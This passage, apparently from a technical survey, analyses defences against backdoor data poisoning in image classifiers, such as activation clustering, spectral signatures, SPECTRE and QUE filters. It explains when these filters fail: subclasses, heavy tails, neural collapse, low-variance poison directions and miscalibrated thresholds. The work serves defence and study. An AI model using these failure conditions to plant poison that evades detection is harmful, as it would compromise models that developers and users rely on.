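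Xiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of parameters. In 512 dimensions, a second component with a full covariance matrix adds 131,841 parameters. With 5,500 images, the log-likelihood must rise by about 103 per image for two components to score better than one on the criterion. In 64 dimensions, it must rise by only 1.7 per image.

If poison makes up 9.1% of the class, lies six standard deviations from the clean images and has the same covariance, adding a second component raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.4 per image. This gain grows with the logarithm of the distance, so no realistic distance would raise it to 103 per image. The test probably succeeded on the compact network because the poison also had a different spread. Finding only one component in a high-dimensional space is therefore not evidence that a class lacks subclasses.

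In one dimension, the criterion makes the opposite mistake and chooses too many components. Suppose 5,000 values follow a t-distribution with an excess kurtosis of 2. The log-likelihood is about 104 units lower under a single fitted Gaussian than under the true distribution, while the criterion adds a penalty of less than 13 units for a second component. It will therefore choose at least two components, typically a narrow one and a wide one with the same centre, although the data has a single peak.

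Two-means clustering always returns two clusters, so it has no such rule. It looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Splitting off a group reduces this average by p(1 − p)δ², so in the bird example two-means would also split off the unusual species rather than the poison.

Even without subclasses, two-means can miss a small attack. Cutting a Gaussian class in half along its widest direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centers by 64% of the variance in that direction. For the clean birds that Tran and colleagues measured, the largest variance was 285, so the cut reduces the average by 181. Splitting off their poison, which was 68 units away, would reduce it more only if the poison made up more than about 4% of the class. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and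 Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) also notes that two-means works poorly when the clusters have very unequal sizes.

The silhouette score measures how distinct the two clusters are. For each example, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the average over all examples approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart. Chen and colleagues, who use two-means in activation clustering, suggest treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Their clean classes scored at most 0.11.

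On CIFAR-10, clean classes can score much higher. In networks trained on clean data, Xiang and colleagues found maximum scores of 0.52 for the wide ResNet, 0.29 for the compact ResNet, 0.24 for DenseNet and 0.23 for MobileNetV2. When they set the threshold for the wide ResNet at 0.52 to avoid false alarms, they missed more than half of the attacks. A silhouette threshold therefore has to be set using clean data passed through the same kind of network.

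### How often ImageNet classes split

Shin and Kim applied the dip test to every ImageNet class in the six networks whose kurtosis they measured. The share of classes with p below 0.05 was 5.4% for ResNet-50, 8.1% for EfficientNet-B4, 10.8% for ViT-B/16, 22.0% for Swin-B, 24.0% for ConvNeXt-B and 24.4% for DINOv2.

These shares probably understate how many classes have subclasses. Shin and Kim tested only the highest-variance direction in each class, so they would have missed a subclass in any other direction. They had also removed the 512 high-variance directions before testing, and those directions are likely to contain differences between classes. A drive inside a computer probably differs from a portable one in much the same way as desktop computers differ from other classes, so this step probably removed that difference too.

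They conclude that the features depart from a Gaussian mainly through heavy tails rather than multiple modes. Even in DINOv2, the network with the most bimodal classes, the median p-value of the dip test was 0.82 and the median kurtosis was low, so the typical class was close to a single Gaussian. Mixture models never separated correct from wrong predictions as well as a nearest-neighbour distance did, and full-covariance mixtures performed worse than a single Gaussian.

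The DINOv2 figures are good evidence about typical classes, but the mixture results are weaker because each component's covariance is estimated from even fewer images than the whole class has. Heavy tails and multiple modes can also be hard to tell apart, since a subclass can raise the kurtosis just as poison can.

*ProtoSeam* (2026) reports a far higher figure, labelling 706 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as mixtures. For 150 training images per class, it measured how far the ResNet-34 features lay from the class average, then fitted both a single Gaussian and a mixture of two to those distances. Some splits have a clear meaning, such as that between built-in and portable hard disks. But a single cluster with a long tail also gives skewed distances, which two Gaussians fit better than one, so the 706 probably include many classes that are only heavy-tailed. The method can also miss an even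 split, because both halves then lie equally far from the average.

*SubFlow* (2026) searched DINOv3 features for dense regions with a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. It reports two or more stable clusters in a substantial fraction of the classes and a single compact cluster in many others. The 15 classes with the clearest structure split into two to four clusters. A defender should therefore expect some classes to have subclasses, but these measurements do not establish how many.

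### Where clustering told poison from subclasses

Chen and colleagues tested whether activation clustering still works when a class contains subclasses. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned images of other digits to it. In a second test, they used a class of warning signs that contained pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights, and added stop signs and speed limit signs with a trigger. The poison made up 15% of the merged digit class when it came from three digits, and 30% of the warning sign class.

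The method reduces the features to ten dimensions and splits each class with two-means. The table gives the share of images the method assigned correctly and the F1 score for the poisoned images, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Source of the poison | Class that received it | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7, 8 and 9 merged | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7, 8 and 9 merged | 99.9% | 99.68% |
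| 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0 | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Stop signs and speed limits | Warning signs | 100% | 100% |

Only the merged digits and the warning signs test the effect of clean subclasses. The other two rows test whether poison from several sources would split into separate clusters.

Chen and colleagues attribute the success to what the network had to learn. A poisoned 6 still resembles a 6, and the network had to distinguish ordinary 6s from the merged class to classify them correctly. It never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8, since both carry the same label. Their plot of the features supports this explanation. The poisoned images lie close to clean images of the digits they came from, while the 7s, 8s and 9s are much less separated. The large share of poison must also have helped, since it increases the benefit of splitting it off.

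After two-means separated the images, the defender would still have had to identify the poisoned cluster. The silhouette score would not have helped, because it was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poison. Nor would the cluster sizes, which were 29% and 71% for the poisoned warning signs and 30% and 70% for the clean merged digits.

A check that takes more compute gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues trained a new network without one cluster, then used it to classify the images in that cluster. The network assigned 99% of the images to their original class when the cluster came from the poisoned warning signs, and classified all of them as warning signs when the cluster came from the clean ones.

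The clustering step is less reliable on CIFAR-10. In one attack, Xiang and colleagues overlaid a faint chessboard pattern on 500 training images. With the wide ResNet, activation clustering removed 88.4% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. With the compact ResNet, it removed 30.6% of the poisoned images and 45% of the clean images in the class. The share of poisoned images removed by the spectral signature filter also fell, from 98.2% to 29.6%, although Xiang and colleagues had specified the poisoned class for both methods.

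They attribute the high false positive rates of activation clustering to classes with several modes. When the poisoned images lie close to the clean ones, two-means splits the class along its clean modes instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. In their plots for the compact network, the two groups mostly overlap, so poor separation contributed to the false positives at least as much as the subclasses did.

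### Whether training erases subclasses

In their explanation, Chen and colleagues assume that training does little to keep subclasses apart. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a stronger effect, called neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards a single point when training continues after the network fits every training label. Complete collapse would remove the subclasses, but it would not help the defender, because the poisoned images carry the same label as the clean ones and would contract to the same point.

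In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found that subclasses can remain distinct inside classes that seem to have collapsed. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. The features contracted into five clusters by the usual measures of neural collapse, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster, even after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

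To measure how much information remained, they reduced each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split it into two groups with k-means. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features, using the ten groups as labels. After they matched the groups to the original classes, the classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the ordinary ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

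The spectral signature filter ranks examples only within a class, so shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves its ranking unchanged. Contraction helps the filter only if subclasses contract more than the poison does. A merged class of aeroplanes and dogs is much like a class of aeroplanes with mislabelled dogs in it, so a network that keeps mislabelled images apart from the rest, as the filter requires, may also keep clean subclasses apart.

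How clearly a subclass separates depends on how much it differs from the rest. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues formed the superclasses at random, the subclasses separated much better. The merged digits 7, 8 and 9 may also have been similar enough to mix.

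The fine structure also depends on the network and how it is trained. Yang and colleagues saw it on the merged CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. They prove that subclasses stay separate in a network with one hidden layer, but the proof requires inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. For inputs as large as a CIFAR-10 image, their example parameters would allow about 13 training images.

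On larger tasks, features often do not collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 10⁻⁴ for MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps.

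Pretrained models can also preserve variation within a class. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a model that matches photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names, reports that differences within a species remained in directions at right angles to the differences between species. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that even while features collapse, the pattern of connections between a layer's units becomes more variable within each class. However, a filter uses the features rather than this pattern of connections.

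### Subclasses that the network handles badly

The subclasses that a defender most needs to keep are often rare ones on which the network already makes many errors. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) study this problem, called hidden stratification, in *No Subclass Left Behind*. If a network makes more errors on one subclass than on another, the features of the two subclasses must differ, because the network's prediction depends only on the features. A rare subclass with a high error rate is therefore likely to lie apart from the rest of its class, where a filter might delete it. Yang and colleagues observed separate subclasses even when the network was equally accurate on them.

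Sohoni and colleagues trained networks on the class labels alone, clustered the features of each class and compared the clusters with subclasses that people had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that is in that cluster. Some results held in only 70% or 80% of the training runs.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
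|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 among the digits 5–9 (80% of runs) | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Men among blond people | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| The same, features from a pretrained network | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy (70% of runs) | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

In features from the network trained to recognise blond hair, the cluster that contained most of the blond men also covered more than a third of the class. In features from a network pretrained on other images, the blond men formed a much purer cluster. The data was the same, so whether a subclass forms a distinct cluster depends partly on the features. Whether that cluster is found also depends on the clustering method. Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, which often missed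 small clusters even when these were well separated. They then split each class into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the spurious ones.

The skin lesion data contains a subclass that closely resembles a backdoor attack, although nobody planted it as one. About half of the photographs of benign lesions include a brightly coloured patch, which works much like a trigger. The patch makes these photographs very easy to classify, and they form a cluster almost completely separate from the other benign ones.

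### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Guo and colleagues argue that clustering alone cannot identify poison, because clean classes also split into clusters. Their defence tests each cluster by its effect on the network. It reduces the features to two dimensions and finds dense regions with DBSCAN, which allows any number of clusters and handles unequal sizes. It then subtracts the average feature of some trusted images of the class from each cluster's average feature.

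The defence adds this difference to the features of trusted images from all other classes. If the network then assigns most of them to the class under test, the defence treats the cluster as poisoned. The reasoning is that a poisoned cluster's difference contains the trigger's effect, whereas the difference between an unusual species and ordinary birds should not turn a truck into a bird.

This check needs trusted images of every class, and it protects only subclasses that form a cluster. The defence treats any image outside every dense region as poisoned, so it can still discard a handful of rare birds, although Guo and colleagues report that such images are usually few. It might also flag the skin lesions with coloured patches, because adding the patch's effect could make malignant lesions look benign to the network. Deleting those photographs would discard genuine data, but flagging them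 would reveal a real weakness in the network.

A person can also look at the images in a cluster. Chen and colleagues displayed small copies of them side by side, and in their poisoned speed-limit class this showed stop signs with a sticker. This check takes little effort and would usually reveal a rare species. It is less useful against attacks that add a faint pattern to correctly labelled images, because a person looking at a cluster of altered bird images would see only ordinary birds.

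## Measuring the rank and shape of the covariance

A filter can still fail on a class with light tails and no subclasses if the clean features vary much more in some directions than in others. A shift of a given size is harder to detect in directions where clean features vary more. The class's covariance matrix describes this variation, so a defender should measure it along with the tails.

### What to compute

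The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, are the variances along the principal directions, and together they form the spectrum.

| Quantity | Formula | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ₁ | The σ² of the bounded covariance assumption |
| Effective rank | (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / λ₁ | How many examples it takes to estimate the high-variance directions |
| Condition number | λ₁ / λ_d | How wrong it is to assume identity covariance, and how unevenly whitening stretches the features |
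| Difference between class covariances | Given at the end of this section | Whether other classes can supply the covariance |

Published figures for effective rank often use another definition. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The two definitions can give very different numbers. If one direction has variance 100 and 1,000 others each have variance 1, the formula in the table gives 11 and the entropy formula gives 724.

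Gupta also wrongly states that the effective rank stays the same under any invertible linear map of the features. Whitening is such a map, and it raises the effective rank to d by making all the eigenvalues equal. Only rotations and uniform rescaling leave the effective rank unchanged, so a defender should compute it on the features before whitening or standardising them.

### Why low rank is a problem for whitening

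Low rank does not violate the Gaussian assumption. If Gaussian features span only 50 of 4,096 dimensions, their projection onto any direction is either Gaussian or constant. They are also sub-Gaussian and have bounded covariance.

Low rank violates the assumption of identity covariance. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a filter that expects a variance of 1 would start deleting clean examples along the wide direction. Dividing all features by ten would reduce the largest variance to 1, but the filter could then miss poison along the narrow directions. If 5% of the class is poison placed ten standard deviations from the mean along one of them, the variance there rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, still far below the 1 that the filter expects.

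Whitening by the true covariance would solve this, but the defender has to estimate the covariance. Gupta cites a standard result that, for sub-Gaussian data, the error of the sample covariance is at most of order λ₁√(r/n), where r is the effective rank and n the number of examples. With r = 11 and 5,000 examples, this bound is about 4.7, ignoring constants. That is small next to the variance of 100 but almost five times the variance of every other direction.

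Whitening requires a covariance estimate with small relative error in every direction. For Gaussian data, this error depends on the ratio d/n and not on the spectrum, so a low effective rank doesn't reduce it. If every true variance is 1, random matrix theory predicts that the sample eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, this range is 0.009 to 3.6. The sample covariance then has a condition number of about 400 and an effective rank of about 1,130, compared with true values of 1 and 4,096.

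Whitening by such an estimate would stretch new clean examples, and any that a robust estimator mistakenly leaves out, more than tenfold along the narrowest direction. With 50 dimensions, the range is only 0.81 to 1.21 and the stretch is about 11%.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance is singular even if the true covariance has full rank. For example, an ImageNet class of 1,300 images in 2,048 dimensions gives at least 749 zero eigenvalues. Artificial Gaussian data with the same number of examples and dimensions shows how much of a measured spectrum comes from the sample size alone.

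### What neural collapse predicts

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports neural collapse, in which the variation within each class becomes negligible during the terminal phase of training. This phase begins once the network classifies every training example correctly. Under neural collapse, the within-class covariance should therefore shrink towards zero.

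The prediction is that the covariance shrinks, which need not change its shape. If every eigenvalue falls a thousandfold, the effective rank and the condition number stay the same. The shrinking therefore does not imply Gupta's claim that the effective rank falls to 1 under collapse. It does affect a filter with a fixed threshold. If all variances have fallen far below 1, even a poisoned class can pass the test, and the filter stops without deleting anything.

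The usual measure of collapse, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* also uses, is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, Σ_B the covariance of the class means, C the number of classes and † the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. The means of ten classes differ in at most nine directions, so with 4,096-dimensional features the measure ignores the other 4,087.

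*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its measure to the directions that the classifier uses, because variance in other directions has no effect on the classifier. But a filter may need those other directions. The network already classifies a poisoned aeroplane as a bird, so the remaining differences between it and clean birds may lie in directions that the classifier does not use. We can therefore infer little from a low collapse score about the covariance that a filter depends on.

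Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* found that the spread of a typical MNIST class was less than a thousandth of the length of its mean, but that features did not fully collapse in large-scale experiments.

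*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. A defender who measures the covariance on held-out images may therefore overestimate the feature variance of the training images that the filter will score.

### Published spectra

Recent papers mostly report the spectrum of pooled data, which can look very different from the spectrum of one class. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured the features of DINOv2-B on 100,000 ImageNet images. Each image gives 256 features, one per patch, and each feature has 768 dimensions. The top 563 directions accounted for 90% of the features' variance, whereas 8 were enough for the raw pixels of the patches. The effective rank of the features,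 apparently by the entropy formula, was 580.

The features appear to form a nearly round cloud, but two steps in the measurement may have made it rounder. The pooled covariance includes the differences between the 1,000 class means, which can add variance in all 768 dimensions. The features had also been normalised, which may have evened out their variances. The covariance of a single class, without that normalisation, could have a much steeper spectrum.

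Other researchers expect steep spectra. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette and Xiao (2026) describe power-law decay as ubiquitous in vision and language data, with the j-th eigenvalue proportional to j^(−a) for some exponent a > 1. They prove that a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation keeps the exponent of its Gaussian input, up to logarithmic factors. Such a layer therefore does not flatten the spectrum before training, though training might.

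If a class had such a spectrum with a = 1.5, its effective rank would be below 2.7 in any number of dimensions. The condition number would be 89 for the top 20 principal directions and 1,000 for the top 100. The data would vary less along each added direction, so whitening would have to stretch them more along it.

The clean bird images of Tran and colleagues are a rare example of feature covariance measured within a single class, although only the largest variances are known. The top two were 285 and 249, so no single direction dominated. The clean variance in the direction of the poison's shift was at most 99, about 35% of the largest, even though the spectral signature filter handled this attack well.

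### How many dimensions SPECTRE can use

SPECTRE whitens the features, so it has to estimate their variance even in directions where they vary little. The covariance theorem behind it requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 poisoned images among 5,500, that is about two billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues therefore project the features onto the top k principal directions of the class before estimating anything.

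This narrows the gap, but with k = 55 the theorem would still require about 366,000 examples, and the 5,500 available would be enough only for k = 6. The estimator also uses the sample less efficiently than these figures suggest, because it subtracts examples from each other in pairs to remove the unknown mean. This leaves 2,750 differences, about 17% of which involve at least one poisoned image. But the subtraction also halves the excess kurtosis of the clean data, which helps because the covariance filter is sensitive to it.

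Hayase and colleagues found no fixed k that worked for every attack. In one attack, the poison was 500 correctly labelled images of deer. A generative network had altered them to make them harder to classify, and each had a small patch in every corner. SPECTRE needed k to be at most 55 for this attack, and at k = 60 it could fail completely. In another attack, the poison was 31 images of trucks labelled as deer, each with one of two coloured pixels, and k had to be at least 85.

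A small k fails when the attack is too weak to put its direction among the top k. At the distance of 68 units that separated the poison from the clean birds, 500 poisoned images add 384 to the variance along the shift, but 31 would add only 28, which the clean variance can exceed in many directions.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure at large k to the clean data not being resilient in the lower principal directions, where heavy tails distort the covariance estimate. This is plausible, but they do not report how heavy the tails are in those directions. Having too few examples would also make large k harder, but going from 55 to 60 dimensions raises the number the theorem requires by only 19%, which seems too little to explain a complete failure.

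Shin and Kim's kurtosis measurements offer an indirect check on this explanation, since they cover what remains after removing the top 512 directions. ResNet-50 had moderately heavy tails there, which fits the explanation. In their ViT-B/16, even the most unusual class stayed close to Gaussian. If the explanation is right, the largest usable k should depend on the network. But SPECTRE's values of k are much smaller than 512, so the two studies cover different parts of the spectrum.

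The solution in SPECTRE is to choose k separately for each dataset:

1. For each k up to a limit, run the filter and remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images.
2. Compute the covariance of the images that remain.
3. Whiten all the images with it, including the removed ones, and average their QUE scores.
4. Keep the k with the highest average.

If the filter removed the right images, the covariance of the remaining images is that of clean data, and the poisoned images stand out strongly against it. The table compares this procedure with two fixed values of k and with the best k for each attack, which one can find only by knowing which images are poisoned.

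| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Adaptive | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

This comparison must leave out some of the weakest attacks, because the full results include attacks with 31 poisoned images in which SPECTRE removed none of the poison. All the attacks compared used deer as the target class. In further tests with other pairs of classes, three different pixels and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison when the attacker labelled deer as cars or frogs as birds. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned features at an earlier layer. They do not report whether another k would have worked.

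Another weakness of the average QUE score is that it rises whenever the removed images differ strongly from the rest, so a clean subclass would also raise it. This did not cause errors on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues computed the score for all ten classes, and the attacked class scored highest in every attack that worked on more than a third of test images. In a dataset with more distinct subclasses, a clean class might score higher than the attacked one.

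### Poison in a low-variance direction

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, analyse what whitening contributes. Their Assumption 1 has three parts:

- The clean features of the target class follow a Gaussian N(μ_c, Σ_c) and the poisoned ones a Gaussian N(μ_p, Σ_p).
- All examples are independent draws from a mixture in which the poison has share ε.
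- The largest eigenvalue of Σ_c^(−1/2) Σ_p Σ_c^(−1/2) is at most some ξ < 1. In other words, after whitening by the clean covariance, the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction.

Under this assumption, they prove that SPECTRE's filter reduces the poison fraction from ε to order ε^m, for any chosen m, with probability 9/10. This takes on the order of d²/ε³ examples and a large enough separation,

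‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖ ≥ c_m √(log(1/ε) + ξ),

where c_m is a constant that depends on m. The separation is in whitened units, so a small shift counts for a lot if it lies in a narrow direction.

To show that robust whitening is necessary, they construct a case that meets the assumption but where simpler filters fail. The clean data has variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is much smaller, δσ². All the poisoned samples lie at a single point along u.

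In a 100-dimensional example, the clean data have variance 1 along a direction u and 100 in every other direction, and 10% of the data is poison located 8 units from the clean mean along u. The total variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 64, or about 6.7, along u and 90 in every other direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is therefore perpendicular to u. The poison projects onto the exact centre of the data and gets the lowest possible score. A filter that deletes the highest-scoring 15% deletes only clean examples, which raises the poison fraction from 10% to 11.8%.

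Whitening with the ordinary sample covariance also fails. It rescales both variances, 6.7 and 90, to 1, so the top direction is arbitrary. Robust whitening uses the clean variances instead, so the variance along u is still 6.7, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. The filter therefore finds u, and the poison lies eight standard deviations from the clean mean.

Wang and colleagues sketch this argument briefly. Two details need correcting, but neither error changes the conclusion. They let σ² grow without adjusting δ, but δ must shrink as σ² grows or the poison no longer meets the separation condition. They also bound the overlap between a random direction and u by 2/d, although it is typically about 1/√d.

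Hayase and colleagues had compared the same three options on real features, using the QUE score and an adaptive k each time. The table gives the number of poisoned images removed in six of their attacks. A periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Sample covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
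| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Poison is often hidden in low-variance directions, and robust whitening exposes it. Ordinary whitening did better than expected from the construction, probably because real poisoned examples vary somewhat among themselves. Some can therefore still have unusually long whitened feature vectors, even when no single direction stands out.

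Assumption 1 fits these features less well. In the one-pixel attack with 500 images, Hayase and colleagues found that after robust whitening the poisoned features varied more than the clean ones along many directions, which contradicts the assumption's third part. The top direction was 35.7 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Ranking the images along the top direction alone left 118 poisoned images, while the QUE score with α = 4 left none. The proof by Wang and colleagues covers only the ranking along the top direction, not the QUE score.

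The Gaussian assumption is more plausible in their federated setting than in image filtering, because each client sends the average feature of its images in a class. In their main test on handwritten digits, each client averages about ten images, which divides the excess kurtosis by ten if the images are independent. The sample size is a bigger problem. Their SPECTRE baseline used k = 32 and re-estimated the covariance from 50 clients in every round. With 15% malicious clients, k²/ε³ is about 300,000.

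### How much the classes differ

A defender short of examples might want to pool the covariances of several classes, or to whiten a suspect class with the covariance of the others. Both require the classes to have similar covariances. Müller and Hein tested this on ImageNet networks. For a class with covariance Σᵢ and a shared covariance Σ, they compute

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2),

which is zero if the two are equal. For a direction u, the number uᵀAu is the relative difference in variance. Their measure is the average of its square over all directions,

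(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)),

averaged again over all classes.

| Network | Measure | Typical difference (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 51% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 49% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 37% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 22% |

The other seven networks measured have values between 0.12 and 0.23. Sampling error contributes little, since for Gaussian data it adds only about 2/n, or 0.0015 for a class of 1,300 images.

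But the measure captures almost only a class's overall spread. A class with 50% more variance than the shared covariance in every direction would score 0.25. A class with 50% more in half of the 1,024 whitened directions and 50% less in the other half would score 0.0005, because a random direction mixes all of them and the differences cancel. The values in the table therefore show that some classes are much more spread out than others. They don't show whether the classes also differ in shape, which matters more for a filter that searches for the widest direction.

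Differences in size alone can cause false alarms. Suppose a clean class has 51% more variance than the covariance used to whiten it, so its whitened variance is 1.51. The class would pass the eigenvalue filter whose thresholds Anderson and Phillips describe if the user expects 10% poison, because the limit is then about 1.7. If the user expects 2%, the limit is about 1.23, and the filter would start deleting clean examples.

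To compare covariance shapes, a defender can whiten one class with the covariance of the others and examine the resulting eigenvalues. For 5,000 Gaussian examples in 50 dimensions, the eigenvalues should lie between about 0.81 and 1.21 if the covariances are equal. If they are all too large or too small by the same factor, the covariances differ only in scale, and one rescaling corrects the difference. If only a few are too large, the class has extra variance in a few directions, which could be natural or caused by poison.

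## How filters fail when the assumptions do not hold

If a filter's assumptions about the clean data are wrong, it can keep deleting examples until few are left, delete clean examples instead of poisoned ones, or search along a direction in which the poison does not stand out. Researchers have observed all three failures, in simulations and on the features of real networks.

### When the stopping rule never fires

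The eigenvalue filter can fail even when the clean data fits its distributional assumption exactly. Anderson and Phillips drew clean points from a 500-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and made a tenth of each sample outliers. The outliers appear to have formed a tight group about 22.4 units from the true mean, as far away as a typical clean point. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true means, averaged over five runs. Its last row gives the distance that theory predicts for the mean of the clean points alone.

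| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filter, standard threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE filter, standard threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| QUE filter, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Clean points alone (predicted) | 1.05 | 1.67 |

With the standard threshold, both filters did far worse than a plain average of all the data, outliers included. When the user expects 10% outliers, the threshold for the largest variance is about 1.7. But with as many dimensions as points, chance alone raises the largest sample variance of clean Gaussian data to about 4. The filter therefore treats clean data as corrupted and deletes some of it. Deleting points makes the problem worse, because with half of them gone, the largest variance should be about 5.8, while the threshold is still 1.7.

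Anderson and Phillips found that the pruning continued until very few points remained. The errors in the table are consistent with this. The average of m clean points lies about √(500/m) from the true mean, so we would expect an error of around 13.49 with about three surviving points and around 20.81 with one.

Their corrected limit, for n points in d dimensions, is

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²,

which is about 6.0 for 500 points. The outliers in this test add 45 to the variance along their direction, so the filter still finds them. It would usually miss a subtler group. If a tenth of the points had the same scatter as clean data and a shift of six standard deviations, the largest variance would typically stay below 6.0. A statistician could live with that, because such a group moves the mean by only 0.6, less than the sampling error. A defender would be left with all of the poison.

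Without the correction, the standard limit is safe only with about 11 examples per dimension if the user expects 10% outliers. If the user expects 1%, the limit is lower and is safe only with about 220 examples per dimension. The CIFAR-10 experiments use 4,096-dimensional features, so they would need about 45,000 examples in the first case and 900,000 in the second, but a class has 5,000.

In this simulation the cause was the sample size. Real features can trigger the same rule because of their covariance, and then more data does not help. Anderson and Phillips did not know the covariance of the real features they tested, so they rescaled the features to an average variance of 1, which makes the largest variance equal to the number of dimensions divided by the effective rank. With 5,000 images and the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet-18, the corrected limit is about 2.1, so the filter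 stops only if the effective rank is at least about 240. A class whose variance follows a steep power law has an effective rank far below that, in the single digits.

A filter can do severe damage even if the features are perfectly Gaussian. If one direction has 50 times the average variance, the filter would have to delete about 70% of the class, outermost points first, before the variance along that direction fell below 2.1. In the test with ResNet-18 features, the eigenvalue filter failed at every sample size up to 5,000.

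Overestimating the scale causes the opposite error. A few distant outliers can inflate the average variance and make the rescaled data look well behaved, so the filter may stop before it has removed subtler outliers. Anderson and Phillips consider this error less serious because a simple distance cut-off removes the distant outliers beforehand.

### Tests on language and image embeddings

Anderson and Phillips tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters in practice. They had ChatGPT write 400 sentences that use "field" for a piece of land and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four language models, MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT, and took each model's final-layer vector for the word "field". These vectors have between 384 and 768 dimensions, so the 400 sentences for each meaning were about as many as the dimensions, or fewer.

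They first used only the sentences about land. They left out one sentence at a time, estimated the mean vector from the others and measured how far the left-out sentence's vector lay from the estimate. No method clearly beat the sample mean. The eigenvalue filter did significantly worse than the sample mean with all four models, although nothing in the data was false.

They then replaced up to 45% of the land sentences with sentences about study, and compared each estimate with the mean of all 400 land vectors. The eigenvalue filter failed badly again and often did worse than the sample mean. The QUE filter came very close to the average of the remaining land vectors with all four models.

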